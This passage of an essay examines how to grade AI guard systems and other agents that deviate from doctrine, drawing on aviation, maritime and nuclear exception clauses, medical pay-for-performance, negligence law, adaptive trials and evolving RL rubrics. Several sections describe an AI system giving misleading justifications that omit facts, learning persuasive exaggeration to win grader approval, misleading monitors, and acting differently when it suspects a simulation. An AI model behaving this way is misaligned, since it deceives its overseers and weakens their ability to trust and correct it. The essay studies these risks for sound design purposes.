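| Somebody notices 1% of them, and all 100 hospitals change | 18.5 | 222 | Latitude |

The 1% matters because, with only 25 uses a year, it would take about 25 years to identify the better procedure from success rates. By then the deviations would have caused 470 more failures, and would have been worthwhile only if the doctrine would otherwise have lasted nearly 28 years.

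People can also mistake a harmful deviation for an improvement, since in this example it still succeeds 92% of the time. If all the hospitals adopted one and kept it for five years, it would cause 2,000 additional failures. The whole advantage of latitude in the last row would disappear if each harmful deviation had even a one-in-4,400 chance of spreading like this. With 10,000 incidents a year, the company would notice within about a month that its failure rate had doubled, and could reverse the change. NASA had flown only 24 missions in nearly five years, so it couldn't rely on catching a mistake this way.

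With these failure rates, deviations would prevent more failures than they caused if more than two in three were improvements, even if nobody learned from them. If only one in 20 is an improvement, the case for latitude depends entirely on what people learn from the deviations.

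## Giving credit for justified deviations

The simplest way to allow for exceptions like Meehl's broken leg is to keep the doctrine and change how graders score individual departures from it. Regulators and courts did this long before anyone trained an AI system.

### Three exception clauses

An exception clause permits deviation under stated conditions and usually requires whoever deviates to report and justify it. The self-defence provisions in American military rules are similar, but the clauses for pilots, ships and nuclear plants are easier to compare.

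The shortest of these rules on justified deviations is in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, a pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

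Ships follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs), which appear in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*. Rule 2 requires mariners to allow for special circumstances that make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". It also does not excuse a crew that follows the rules but neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or by the circumstances, so a captain who obeyed the other rules can still be at fault for a collision.

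The nuclear clause came out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. During such an accident, operators may need to shut off certain tanks of emergency cooling water to keep nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this while the pressure was still high, because nobody had foreseen the need when the plant was licensed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives this example in the proposal that introduced the clause (NRC, 1982), and explains that its regulations had allowed no departures from a licence under any circumstances.

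The current text, in the eCFR, permits a reasonable departure in an emergency when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect the public as well is immediately apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) adds that more senior staff, if available, make the decision, even if they hold no operator's licence. The plant must then notify the NRC within an hour, under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

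| | Pilots | Ships | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Departure necessary to avoid immediate danger | Emergency in which no adequate permitted action is apparent |
| Who decides | Pilot in command | Officer in charge of the ship | Licensed senior operator or a superior |
| Duty to report | To controllers promptly, if departing from a clearance; to the FAA on request | None in Rule 2 | To the NRC within an hour |
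| Who judges afterwards | FAA | Courts | NRC |

A group that reviewed the Three Mile Island accident wanted the most senior NRC staff available to approve each departure. The NRC refused, because this would have shifted responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and its staff on site might not have been qualified to decide. It planned to review each departure afterwards and take action only if the departure had been unreasonable. But it admitted that the draft gave its staff no standards for judging this.

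Courts have developed such standards for ships over more than a century. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, mainly discusses how they apply to the ship with right of way, which must hold its course and speed while the other ship keeps clear. If it departs from this rule, its owners must prove that the danger was immediate and clear, that the departure was likely to avoid a collision, and that the crew did no more than necessary. Courts make generous allowance for decisions made under pressure, and do not blame a captain when only later facts show that he acted too early or too late.

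Courts are equally unwilling to let hindsight justify a departure. In August 2020, the *FMG Sydney* and the *MSC Apollo* collided off Tianjin, China. The *Apollo*'s side argued that the *Sydney*, which had right of way, should have turned to port. The English court held that the *Sydney* did not have to make that turn, even if it would have prevented the collision, because the rules did not permit it. Captains use the rules to predict how other ships will move, so a captain who improvises may steer into the path of one who is obeying them.

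Repeated departures can also lead to a better rule. Under the older collision rules, a ship with right of way could be at fault if it took evasive action too soon, even when the other ship was plainly failing to keep clear. The current rules let that ship act as soon as the other's failure is apparent. Courts now come close to requiring it to act, and in a 1985 case one court assigned 30% of the blame to a ship that had waited too long.

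All three clauses are for emergencies in which following the rule would be dangerous. They don't cover someone who has thought of a better routine procedure. In the hospital network, checking one more signal before isolating a segment would probably fail the nuclear test, because isolating at once is permitted, obvious and successful 96% of the time. But delaying isolation because a patient's ventilator depends on the suspect segment would probably pass. Exception clauses work best where doctrine is right on average but wrong in cases the agent can recognise.

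How much an authority learns from departures depends on which ones must be reported to it. The NRC should hear about every authorised departure, including those that ended well. The FAA receives a written report only when it asks, and it is probably more likely to ask after something has gone wrong.

### Leaving patients out of the score

The British scheme that pays family doctors for performance used a milder form of exception, called exception reporting. Doctors could leave a patient out of the count for a target if the patient had ignored three invitations to attend, refused treatment, was too frail to benefit, or met one of a few other listed criteria. A practice where 60 of 100 diabetic patients met a target scored 60%, but if it exempted ten of the other 40, it scored 60 out of 90, or 67%.

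The arithmetic gives doctors a reason to exempt patients who miss the target. In *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008) examined 8,105 practices and found that the median practice exempted 5.3% of patients in 2005–06. They saw little evidence of widespread gaming. Exemption rates were highest for targets that involved giving treatments or achieving results such as a certain blood pressure, and lowest for routine checks. This pattern is consistent with honest exemptions, because a drug is unsuitable for more people than a blood pressure reading is, but also with gaming, because the targets for treatments and results are the hardest to meet.

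Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, looked for gaming more directly, using data from Scotland. Practices that had fallen short of the maximum payment in the first year, and so had more to gain, exempted more patients in the second. Some gaming therefore seems likely, but a median exemption rate of 5.3% suggests that most doctors did not abuse the system. It probably helped that the list of allowed reasons was short and that inspectors could check exemptions against patients' records.

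An exemption protects a patient from an unsuitable target but does little to correct the target, because the score leaves out exempted patients. The authority would have to study the exemptions themselves. If doctors exempted a third of patients from one target and hardly any from the others, that target would be worth reviewing.

### How courts grade departures from custom

Courts deciding negligence cases often have to consider whether following a trade's usual practice is enough. The classic American case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of them off the New Jersey coast. A radio weather report would have persuaded the captains to take shelter, but they had only their own private radios, which were broken. Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp* notes that the industry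 had no custom of supplying radios.

The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the opinion that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The court didn't need accident rates to say this, because a radio was cheap and its benefit was obvious.

*The T.J. Hooper* penalizes people for following a bad custom, but it doesn't protect those who try something new and fail. In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Parchomovsky and Stein argue that when courts use custom as the benchmark for liability, they in effect tax innovators and subsidise people who copy conventional methods.

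Suppose a customary treatment seriously injures 4% of patients, a new one injures 2%, and each injury costs $1 million. In the extreme case, a court excuses every injury from the customary treatment and makes the doctor pay for every injury from the new one. The new treatment saves patients an average of $20,000 each, but it costs the doctor who uses it an average of $20,000 per patient in damages. Every doctor therefore has good reason to wait until her colleagues have adopted it.

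Real courts are less extreme, although in medical cases they have traditionally given professional custom much more weight than Hand gave the custom of tug owners. Greenberg's *Medical Malpractice and New Devices* also finds that doctors who adopt a new device early run some risk of liability. Parchomovsky and Stein are surely right about the direction of the incentive, but how much harm it does is less clear, because the same liability discourages new methods that are worse than the customary ones, and these may outnumber the better ones.

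### What the grader of a single action doesn't know

Businesses have the opposite problem, because software can compare thousands of records with the prescribed procedure and flag every mismatch, most of which may not matter. Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, propose five steps for sorting them:

1. Check whether the record is wrong.
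2. Check whether the written procedure is wrong or out of date.
3. Check whether the case is a legitimate exception. A tax payment, for example, has no purchase order because taxes never do.
4. Group the remaining deviations with similar ones, and judge whether together they help or harm the business.
5. Judge whether a response would be worth its cost.

The business should then adopt the helpful deviations, prevent the harmful ones, and ignore those that make no difference or would cost too much to address.

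Somebody grading a one-shot protective action can carry out the first and third steps. The second is much harder because nobody knows whether the doctrine is right. The fourth requires similar cases and some knowledge of what the deviations led to. A company can see whether skipping an approval saves time or loses money, but a single hospital has too few intrusions to see the effect of checking first.

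Grohs and colleagues tested the framework on eight experienced analysts, who found it useful and mostly reached similar assessments. The researchers did not test whether those assessments were right, because the invented examples left too much open to interpretation. They also left out the intentions of the person who deviated, because people who mean well may not foresee the consequences. A grader who gives credit for good reasons should therefore check the facts behind them.

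### A grading rule for the hospital network

The hospital could give its guard system full marks for isolating the suspect segment at once, as the doctrine requires. It could also give full marks for a deviation that meets three conditions:

- The system recorded its reasons before acting, in a log that it can't alter.
- The reasons rest on facts about the incident that the doctrine did not consider and that the grader can verify.
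- The action stayed within a harm limit that the hospital had set in advance, such as a delay of at most three minutes with no connection left open to other wards.

Any other deviation gets no marks, and the outcome doesn't affect the grade. The record made beforehand prevents the system from inventing a reason once it knows the result. The harm limit resembles the rule at sea that a departure go no further than necessary, but the hospital sets the limit before the emergency.

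Suppose a ventilator sends its alarms through the suspect segment, and the doctrine doesn't mention ventilators. The system records this, blocks all other traffic, and keeps the alarm connection open for two minutes while a nurse goes to the bedside. This is a good deviation and gets full marks, even if the intruder does damage in those two minutes.

In another incident, the system waits three minutes without recording a reason, and the alert turns out to be false. A grader who looked only at the outcome would approve, since the ward kept all its systems. Under the rule, the system gets no marks because it was only lucky.

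In a third, more troublesome case, the system correctly reports that a scheduled backup could explain the unusual traffic, that the doctrine doesn't mention backups, and that a three-minute wait is within the limit. But it omits that the traffic is going to an address outside the hospital, where no backup would go. During the wait, the intruder steals patient records.

| Deviation | Strict process grading | Outcome grading | Proposed rule |
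|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ventilator's alarms connected | No marks | Depends on the intruder | Full marks |
| Waits for no stated reason and is lucky | No marks | Full marks | No marks |
| Waits for a plausible but misleading reason | No marks | No marks | Full marks, unless the grader notices the omission |

The grader could catch the omission only by comparing the justification with everything the system had seen. Even if the grader doesn't do this, the harm limit still helps because it kept the intruder out of the other wards.

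The rule also does little to support the better procedure in this example, checking one more signal in every incident. A strict grader would give the check no marks because "another signal might be informative" isn't a fact about a particular incident. A lenient grader could accept that reason, but it would then excuse almost any delay. So although the rule can allow exceptions to the doctrine, it can't easily show that the doctrine is wrong from the start.

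### What an AI system would learn from the rule

Under this rule, a deviation can never score more than isolating at once, and it scores less whenever the grader wrongly rejects a sound reason. Training would therefore still discourage good deviations. In the earlier example of an unusual case, the untrained model deviates 95% of the time, and *β*, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1. If graders accept 90% of its justifications, the trained model deviates in 87% of such cases. If they accept only half, it deviates in 11%. Both rates are far higher than the one in 1,200 that results when every deviation scores zero, but preserving most good deviations requires very reliable graders.

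Rule 2 and *The T.J. Hooper* suggest correcting this by penalizing conformity when an obvious fact shows that it will do harm. A guard system that cut off a ventilator listed in its own records would then lose marks. This would give it a reason to look for such facts, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

Exaggeration is the main weakness of this approach. Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so a system trained on this rule learns to write persuasive justifications, whether or not its decisions are sound. Suppose graders accept 10% of clumsy justifications for bad deviations and 60% of persuasive ones, and 5% of the untrained model's justifications for bad deviations are persuasive. With *β* at 0.1, training raises that share to 89%. Bad deviations become rarer, because isolating at once still scores higher, but graders now accept 54% of the remaining ones, up from 12.5%. The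 system may be no better at judging when to deviate in these cases.

Bad deviations might not become rarer if the system has another source of reward. Suppose it also earns half a point whenever it keeps a ward online. A bad deviation with a persuasive justification then earns 1.1 points on average, compared with 1 point for isolating at once. Many developers would add such a reward for sensible reasons.

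The numbers are invented, but plausible reasoning has already misled step-by-step graders and one of Anthropic's monitors.

The hospital could borrow the short list of reasons from the British scheme. The guard system would select "life-support device on segment" instead of writing an essay, and separate software would check the hospital's equipment inventory, so persuasive writing would not help the guard system. But a list covers only exceptions that somebody has already thought of, so it would not have included Wagner Dodge's escape fire. GUIDER has the same limit, because its several valid paths all come from existing guidelines.

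The system could still describe unlisted reasons in a separate report that has no effect on its grade. Engineers would read these reports for ideas, and the system would have less incentive to embellish them. The reports would keep some of the information that a list leaves out, but the system would still get no credit for acting on an unlisted reason, even a good one.

Requiring approval before the system acts, as nuclear plants do, would help only if the approver could see the network independently. A technician who relied on the system's account could be persuaded as easily as a grader, and waiting for an answer would use up part of the three minutes. The harm limit is the hardest condition to get around with a persuasive argument, because software outside the guard system can enforce it by cutting off the segment when the time runs out.

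## Revising doctrine while agents are held to it

Scoring departures from doctrine more fairly can protect good exceptions, but it does little to expose a doctrine that was wrong from the start. To find such errors, an authority can grade each agent on whether it followed the doctrine and use the pooled outcomes of many agents to grade the doctrine itself. Nobody then has to break a rule to improve it, provided the doctrine includes some variation in what agents do.

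In the hospital network, the company that supplies the guard systems could write the variation into the rule. Software would randomly assign each incident at its start, so that in one out of ten the system would have to check one more signal first, and in the rest it would have to isolate at once. A system that followed its assignment would get full marks. With 10,000 incidents a year, the company would learn in about eight months that checking first is better.

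### Trials inside routine care

British hospitals did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), the UK's chief medical officers asked doctors to enrol patients in three national trials. They strongly discouraged using unproven drugs outside a trial, calling it "a wasted opportunity to create information that will benefit others". Official advice therefore favoured letting a computer choose the treatment over giving an unproven drug on a hunch. By August, according to PharmaTimes' *CMOs urge trusts to continue recruiting for RECOVERY trial* (2020), officials wanted hospitals to offer every patient a place in a trial by default and to enrol 60% of those eligible, which was in effect an adherence target for taking part in experiments.

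The trial in that headline, RECOVERY, randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care or one of several drugs. It began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) explains that busy wards could manage the trial because staff needed just 20 minutes of training and filled in two one-page forms per patient, one when the patient joined and one at the end. National health records supplied much of the remaining data.

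RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020 and announced its result for the steroid dexamethasone on 16 June, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* reports that the drug cut deaths by 36% among patients on ventilators and by 18% among those receiving only oxygen. It also notes that the trial had no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. That matters less when the outcome is death than when it is a judgement about symptoms. RECOVERY also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors had used widely, didn't work. By April 2023, the trial had enrolled more than 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed practice.

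A trial can also test something that official guidance already recommends. British guidance told hospital doctors to give antiviral drugs for flu, although no randomized trial had shown that the drugs help patients hospitalized with it. The health department's chief scientific adviser wrote to doctors that, for hospitals in the national trials, assigning flu patients at random was "entirely in keeping with good clinical practice and our guidance" (Chappell 2024). Doctors elsewhere were to keep following the guidance. Before the trials, only 62% of flu patients in hospital had been getting the drugs in routine care, but this variation had not settled whether the drugs worked.

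REMAP-CAP, which studies severe pneumonia, has been running for longer. Researchers conceived it after the 2009 flu pandemic, and it has enrolled more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. It was already under way when Covid-19 arrived. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* describes how such a trial can fit into ordinary work by letting a doctor who is entering treatment orders in the electronic record choose random assignment instead. A patient can take part in several comparisons at once, and nearly half of REMAP-CAP's patients have done so.

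In trials of this type, researchers also estimate the probability that each treatment is best at set intervals and assign new patients in proportion, as *Trial Refresh* explains. If one treatment has an 80% chance of being best, about 80% of the next patients receive it. Fewer people get the worse treatment, and the trial still collects some evidence about it.

Random assignment matters even when an authority has excellent records. Buccheri and colleagues report that data from a Swedish heart registry seemed to show that a new kind of stent raised the risk of death. Swedish doctors cut their use of it from about 60% in 2005 to 15% in 2007, but long-term results from randomized trials did not confirm the danger. Researchers later used the same registry to run a trial called TASTE, which randomly assigned 7,244 heart attack patients to have the artery opened either with or without first sucking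 out the clot. The suction made no difference to deaths, and Swedish hospitals largely gave it up before European guidelines advised against it.

### How many cases to vary

Manski proposes what he calls adaptive diversification, in which an authority splits similar cases between treatments in order to learn, and shifts the split as results come in. The authority can choose the split that minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the extra harm compared with using the best treatment for everyone.

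Suppose the hospital's engineers know that isolating at once fails 4% of the time, and believe that checking first fails somewhere between 1% and 10% of the time. The system checks first in a share *s* of incidents. If checking first fails only 1% of the time, the regret is 3(1 − *s*) percentage points, because each isolation adds three points of risk. If it fails 10% of the time, the regret is 6*s*. The two are equal when *s* is one third, which limits the regret to at most two points, compared with up to three for always isolating and up to six for always checking first. If later results narrow the range to between 1% and 3%, the system should check first every time.

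One third is a lot of variation for a protective action. If checking first did fail 10% of the time, a year at that split would cause 200 extra failures in 10,000 incidents. An authority that wants a firmer guarantee can start by deciding how much loss it will accept.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, show how. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Wu and colleagues add a default option and require that, after every round *t*,

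*X*<sub>1</sub> + … + *X*<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ (1 − *α*) × (*B*<sub>1</sub> + … + *B*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *X* is the reward from the option chosen in each round and *B* is what the default would have earned. Their example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10% behind the revenue of the current one, so *α* is 0.1. The learner keeps track of a budget, which is how far its total is above the minimum. Each use of the default adds to the budget. The learner tries something else only when the budget would stay positive even on a pessimistic estimate of the result.

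In the hospital network, an incident that ends well could count as 1 and a failure as 0, so isolating at once earns 0.96 on average. Set *α* at 1%, and assume the worst about checking first by counting every trial of it as a total loss. If the system checks first in *m* of *t* incidents, the constraint becomes

0.96(*t* − *m*) ≥ 0.99 × 0.96*t*

which simplifies to *m* ≤ 0.01*t*. The system can therefore check first in at most 1% of incidents, and has to isolate 99 times before it can afford its first trial. At that rate, 100 trials a year, the comparison would again take more than six years.

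Most of that delay comes from the pessimistic assumption. If the engineers can be sure that checking first fails at most 8% of the time, each trial loses at most 0.04, and the same 1% budget allows the system to check first in 24% of incidents. The comparison then takes about four months. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose relaxes this assumption automatically, because it uses a lower confidence bound that rises as good results accumulate. They prove that the constraint adds a limited amount to the learner's total losses, whereas the simpler method of saving up a budget before experimenting multiplies those losses.

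None of this protects against a single irreversible disaster, because the constraint applies to a total. Suppose one delay in 1,000 lets an intruder destroy the hospital's backups and close it for months. If that counts as one failed incident, it uses up no more of the budget than a minor failure. A hundred delays a year would carry almost a 10% chance of that disaster. Scoring it at −1,000 wouldn't rule it out either, because that would subtract only about one point per delay on average, and the constraint would still allow delays in about 1% of incidents.

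Wu and colleagues' main version is also about expected rewards, so an unlucky disaster doesn't count as a breach. Later versions are stricter. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, which would stop further experiments after a disaster but can't reverse it. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each choice to have an expected reward close to the default's. For the hospital, checking first would then have to fail less than 5% of the time, which nobody can know before trying it. An average can also still hide a rare catastrophe, so the hospital needs a harm limit for each action as well, like the one in its rule for grading deviations. For example, no trial could leave a connection to the backups open, however large the budget had grown.

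### Doctrine with an expiry date

A rule that passed a trial can still go out of date, because the trial only shows what worked while it was running. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes how Shekelle and colleagues tested this in 2001, using limited literature searches and a survey of clinical experts. Of 17 guidelines, 13 needed updating. The researchers estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but half were out of date after 5.8 years. Nobody had validated their method of deciding when a guideline was out of date.

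A whole guideline can need updating because of a few of its recommendations, so individual recommendations should last longer than whole guidelines. In 2014, Martínez García and colleagues found that about one in five recommendations was out of date after three years. Their plan for the study, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, counts a recommendation as obsolete from the date of the first key publication that could change it.

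An authority could give each rule an expiry date. Unless the authority renewed the rule by then, graders would stop penalizing departures from it, though it could remain as advice. A rule that everyone forgot to review would then lose its penalties instead of keeping them, as it does now. But if four in five recommendations are still valid after three years, letting them all lapse would free agents from many more good rules than bad ones. A committee short of time might also renew everything without reviewing it. Expiry dates work only if someone has time to do the reviews.

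Living guidelines spread that work out. Their authors keep searching for new evidence and revise individual recommendations when something important appears, rather than rewriting the whole document every few years. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 such guidelines. Recommendations lasted a median of 739 days before being changed or withdrawn, and those on interventions lasted a median of 354 days. Evidence on Covid-19 accumulated unusually fast, so most fields would not need revisions this often.

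Revising doctrine quickly causes a problem when grading is slow. American hospitals' payments depend on care they gave about two years earlier. If treatment recommendations lasted only a year, hospitals would be paid for following rules that the authority had already replaced. That would be fair to the hospitals, which had to follow the rules of the time, but the payments would no longer encourage the treatment the authority wants.

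### Grading only the firm parts

Authorities can also say how sure they are of each rule. The international guideline of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) contains 129 statements, and the panel labels its recommendations by strength ("recommend" or "suggest") and by the certainty of the evidence (from high to very low). Where the evidence supports no recommendation, the panel says so, and sometimes adds an "in our practice" statement about what its own members do. For example, the panel made no recommendation on methylene blue, a last-resort drug for dangerously low blood pressure, but reported that 69% of its members never or almost never use it for this purpose and 23% sometimes do. *Surviving sepsis*, an article from the University of Michigan, the home institution of one of the panel's leaders, explains that these statements are not formal recommendations and that such gaps in the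 evidence should be priorities for research.

A grader could score doctors only on the firm parts of such a guideline and leave the rest to judgement or trials. The grader would have to choose which of the two labels to use, because they often conflict.

| Advice | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use starch solutions to restore fluids | Recommend | High |
| Ventilate severely injured lungs with small breaths | Recommend | High |
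| Give antibiotics for possible septic shock at once, ideally within an hour | Recommend | Very low |
| Give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram within three hours | Suggest | Low |
| Measure lactate | Suggest | Low |

The panel makes a firm recommendation on antibiotics despite very weak evidence, presumably because waiting could kill a patient in shock. That is a good reason for a doctor to hurry but a weaker reason to penalize one who takes 70 minutes, as the trouble with the four-hour limit for pneumonia showed. Certainty of evidence is therefore a better label for graders to use than strength of recommendation, since a penalty is easiest to justify when the authority has good evidence that departing from the rule does harm. SEP-1, the American sepsis measure, currently scores hospitals on both steps in the table that the panel only suggests.

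Grading only the steps that are certain to be right would leave most sepsis care ungraded, including some steps that nearly every specialist considers essential. An authority might reasonably make an exception for a step where a mistake would be fatal, but it should then say that it is enforcing a judgement and arrange a trial if one is possible.

### Rubrics that change during training

AI developers can revise their grading criteria much faster than a guideline committee can, sometimes at every step of training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research reports. A second model searched the web and wrote initial criteria for each question, which stayed in force throughout training. At each step, the second model also compared several of the new reports and wrote further criteria. Some rewarded strengths that the existing list had missed, and others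 penalized tricks, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. Software then deleted any new criterion on which all the reports scored the same and kept those that separated the reports most. Training without the new criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap grew as training went on.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared the current model's answers with an earlier version's to find new grading criteria, which they added to a list written by people. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 46.4% with the fixed list and 55.0% with the expanded one. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose only from 36.2% to 38.1%.

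Results since then have been mixed. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a small model to write video scripts and replaced a criterion only when every current script had earned full marks on it. The best replacements penalized a flaw that some of the scripts still had. This method scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed criteria. But the method from *DR Tulu*, adapted to the same task, scored 70.4, worse than the fixed criteria. Tian and colleagues suggest that such methods can discard criteria that are still useful. *EvoRubric* (2026) compares a fixed rubric with one that evolved outside the model being trained. The average scores were almost identical, at 52.90 and 53.19 in one set of tests and 59.05 and 59.07 in another.

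These methods mainly address rubrics that are incomplete or easy to game. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with loopholes from rubrics that fail to cover a new trick, and proposes updating them as the tricks appear. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random part of the rubric, which makes the full rubric harder to exploit. But most of these methods would preserve a mistaken doctrine. Shao and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues keep their original criteria, *EvoRubric* holds its base rubric fixed, and *MetaRubric* (2026) preserves the requirements that the initial rubric was meant to express. If "isolate at once" were in the original rubric, it would survive every revision. The method in *RARE* could replace it once every system obeyed it, but a rule isn't shown to be wrong by every system obeying it, and the systems would probably keep obeying it out of habit.

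*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using outcomes to grade doctrine. Its model attempts the same mathematics problem several times and proposes criteria for good reasoning. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates with getting the right answer at more than 0.2. Training also rewards the model for proposing criteria that pass this test. The model generally outperformed one trained only on whether its answers were right.

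The method depends on answers that software can check and on repeated attempts at the same problem. It would also work poorly when failures are rare. If guard systems checked first in half of all incidents, the correlation between checking first and a good outcome would be only about 0.06, even though checking first halves the failure rate, so the test would reject the better procedure. A hospital could lower the threshold, but it would then need thousands of incidents to tell a real correlation from chance. If every system isolated immediately, there would be no correlation to calculate.

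In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) warn that when a model and its criteria change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's mistakes. An authority that lets its rubrics evolve therefore needs some measure of quality independent of both the model and the rubrics, such as verified outcomes.

### Versions and retraining

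Developers revise the documents behind their rubrics more slowly. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the text will probably look wrong in hindsight, commits to revising it, and describes asking its models for feedback. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, along with a public record of the changes, and has surveyed the public to look for passages to amend. OpenAI's approach makes it easier for outsiders to see which rule applied when, while Anthropic's gives more attention to the model's own objections. Each company decides when one of its rules has failed, and neither document states, for each rule, what evidence would be enough to change it.

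Graders should record which version of the doctrine they applied. Suppose version 3 of the hospital's rule requires systems to isolate at once, and version 4 requires them to check first. A system that isolated at once in March, under version 3, passed, and one that did the same in May, under version 4, failed. If the developer trains the next model on all the recorded passes, it will learn the withdrawn rule from the March incidents. If the records include the version and a full log of each incident, the developer can regrade the March incidents under version 4.

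Editing the document also doesn't change a model that has already learned the old version. In the earlier example, a model that deviated 5% of the time did so only 0.7% of the time after training with *β* at 0.5. Suppose the deviation was always to check first, and version 4 now gives checking first one point more than isolating. If the developer continues from the latest model and penalizes drift from it, the new training only brings the rate back to 5%. Starting again from the original model would raise it to 28%. Both rates are too low, so the developer would also have to use a smaller penalty or train on examples of the new procedure. In the meantime, the developer could put the new rule in the model's instructions, which helped GPT-4 a great deal with the revised hepatitis B guideline.

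### Actions too rare for a trial

Some protective actions are so rare that no trial or bandit algorithm will ever have enough cases to evaluate them. For these actions, authorities have to learn from something other than the final outcome.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so comparing procedures by their near misses takes fewer incidents. Suppose that in 20% of incidents the intruder reaches a second part of the network, usually without doing serious harm, and that checking first would lower this to 10%. Showing the difference would take about 200 incidents under each procedure, compared with 1,140 for serious failures. But near misses and disasters may have different causes. A procedure could keep more intruders out of the second part of the network but cut off more wards, and a count of intrusions would show only the improvement. People also have to treat a near miss as a warning,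 which NASA failed to do with the shuttle's damaged seals.

Simulations can supply any number of cases and can replay the same emergency under two procedures. They are best at finding faults that follow from known facts, such as a rule that disconnects the ventilators. But whoever builds the simulation has to decide how the enemy behaves, and may make the same assumption as whoever wrote the doctrine. A hijacking exercise in early 2001 would probably have featured hijackers who wanted to negotiate, and crews who cooperated would have done well in it. An AI system may also act differently if it believes an emergency is simulated, so an exercise may not predict what it will do in a real emergency.

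A third possibility is recorded dissent. The agent follows the doctrine but logs what it would have done otherwise, and why, before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the guard systems isolate at once in all 10,000 incidents in a year and record an objection in 500, on the grounds that the alert is a false alarm. Investigators later find that 400 of the 500 were false alarms, compared with 1,000 of the other 9,500. The company has learned, without taking any risk, that the systems are good at recognising false alarms and that isolation was unnecessary in those 400 cases.

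The company has not learned what would have happened in the other 100 incidents, where the intruder was real and a delay might have been disastrous. Recorded dissent can show that a doctrine was unnecessary or did badly in certain cases, but it seldom shows that the alternative would have done better, because nobody tried it. Recorded dissent is mainly useful for identifying where a trial would be worthwhile. The company could choose at random between isolating and checking first in those 500 incidents a year and leave the rest alone.

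If graders reward objections, the objections can become more persuasive without becoming sounder, as can justifications for deviating. Rewarding only predictions that investigators can check later, such as whether the alert was false, would be safer. Training on the doctrine may also reduce dissent, since a model that has learned always to isolate may stop identifying reasons not to. The company could guard against this by keeping a copy of the model from before that training, giving it the same incidents, and recording the actions it proposes without carrying them out. The copy would lack information about newer kinds of attack, so the company would have to add that information without training the copy on the doctrine.

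Recording dissent is not enough when the agent can already see that following the rule will kill someone. If a system isolates a ventilator's alarms because a rule requires it and logs a well-reasoned objection, the objection helps the next patient, but the system has still harmed the current one. The hospital would therefore still need an exception clause for such cases.
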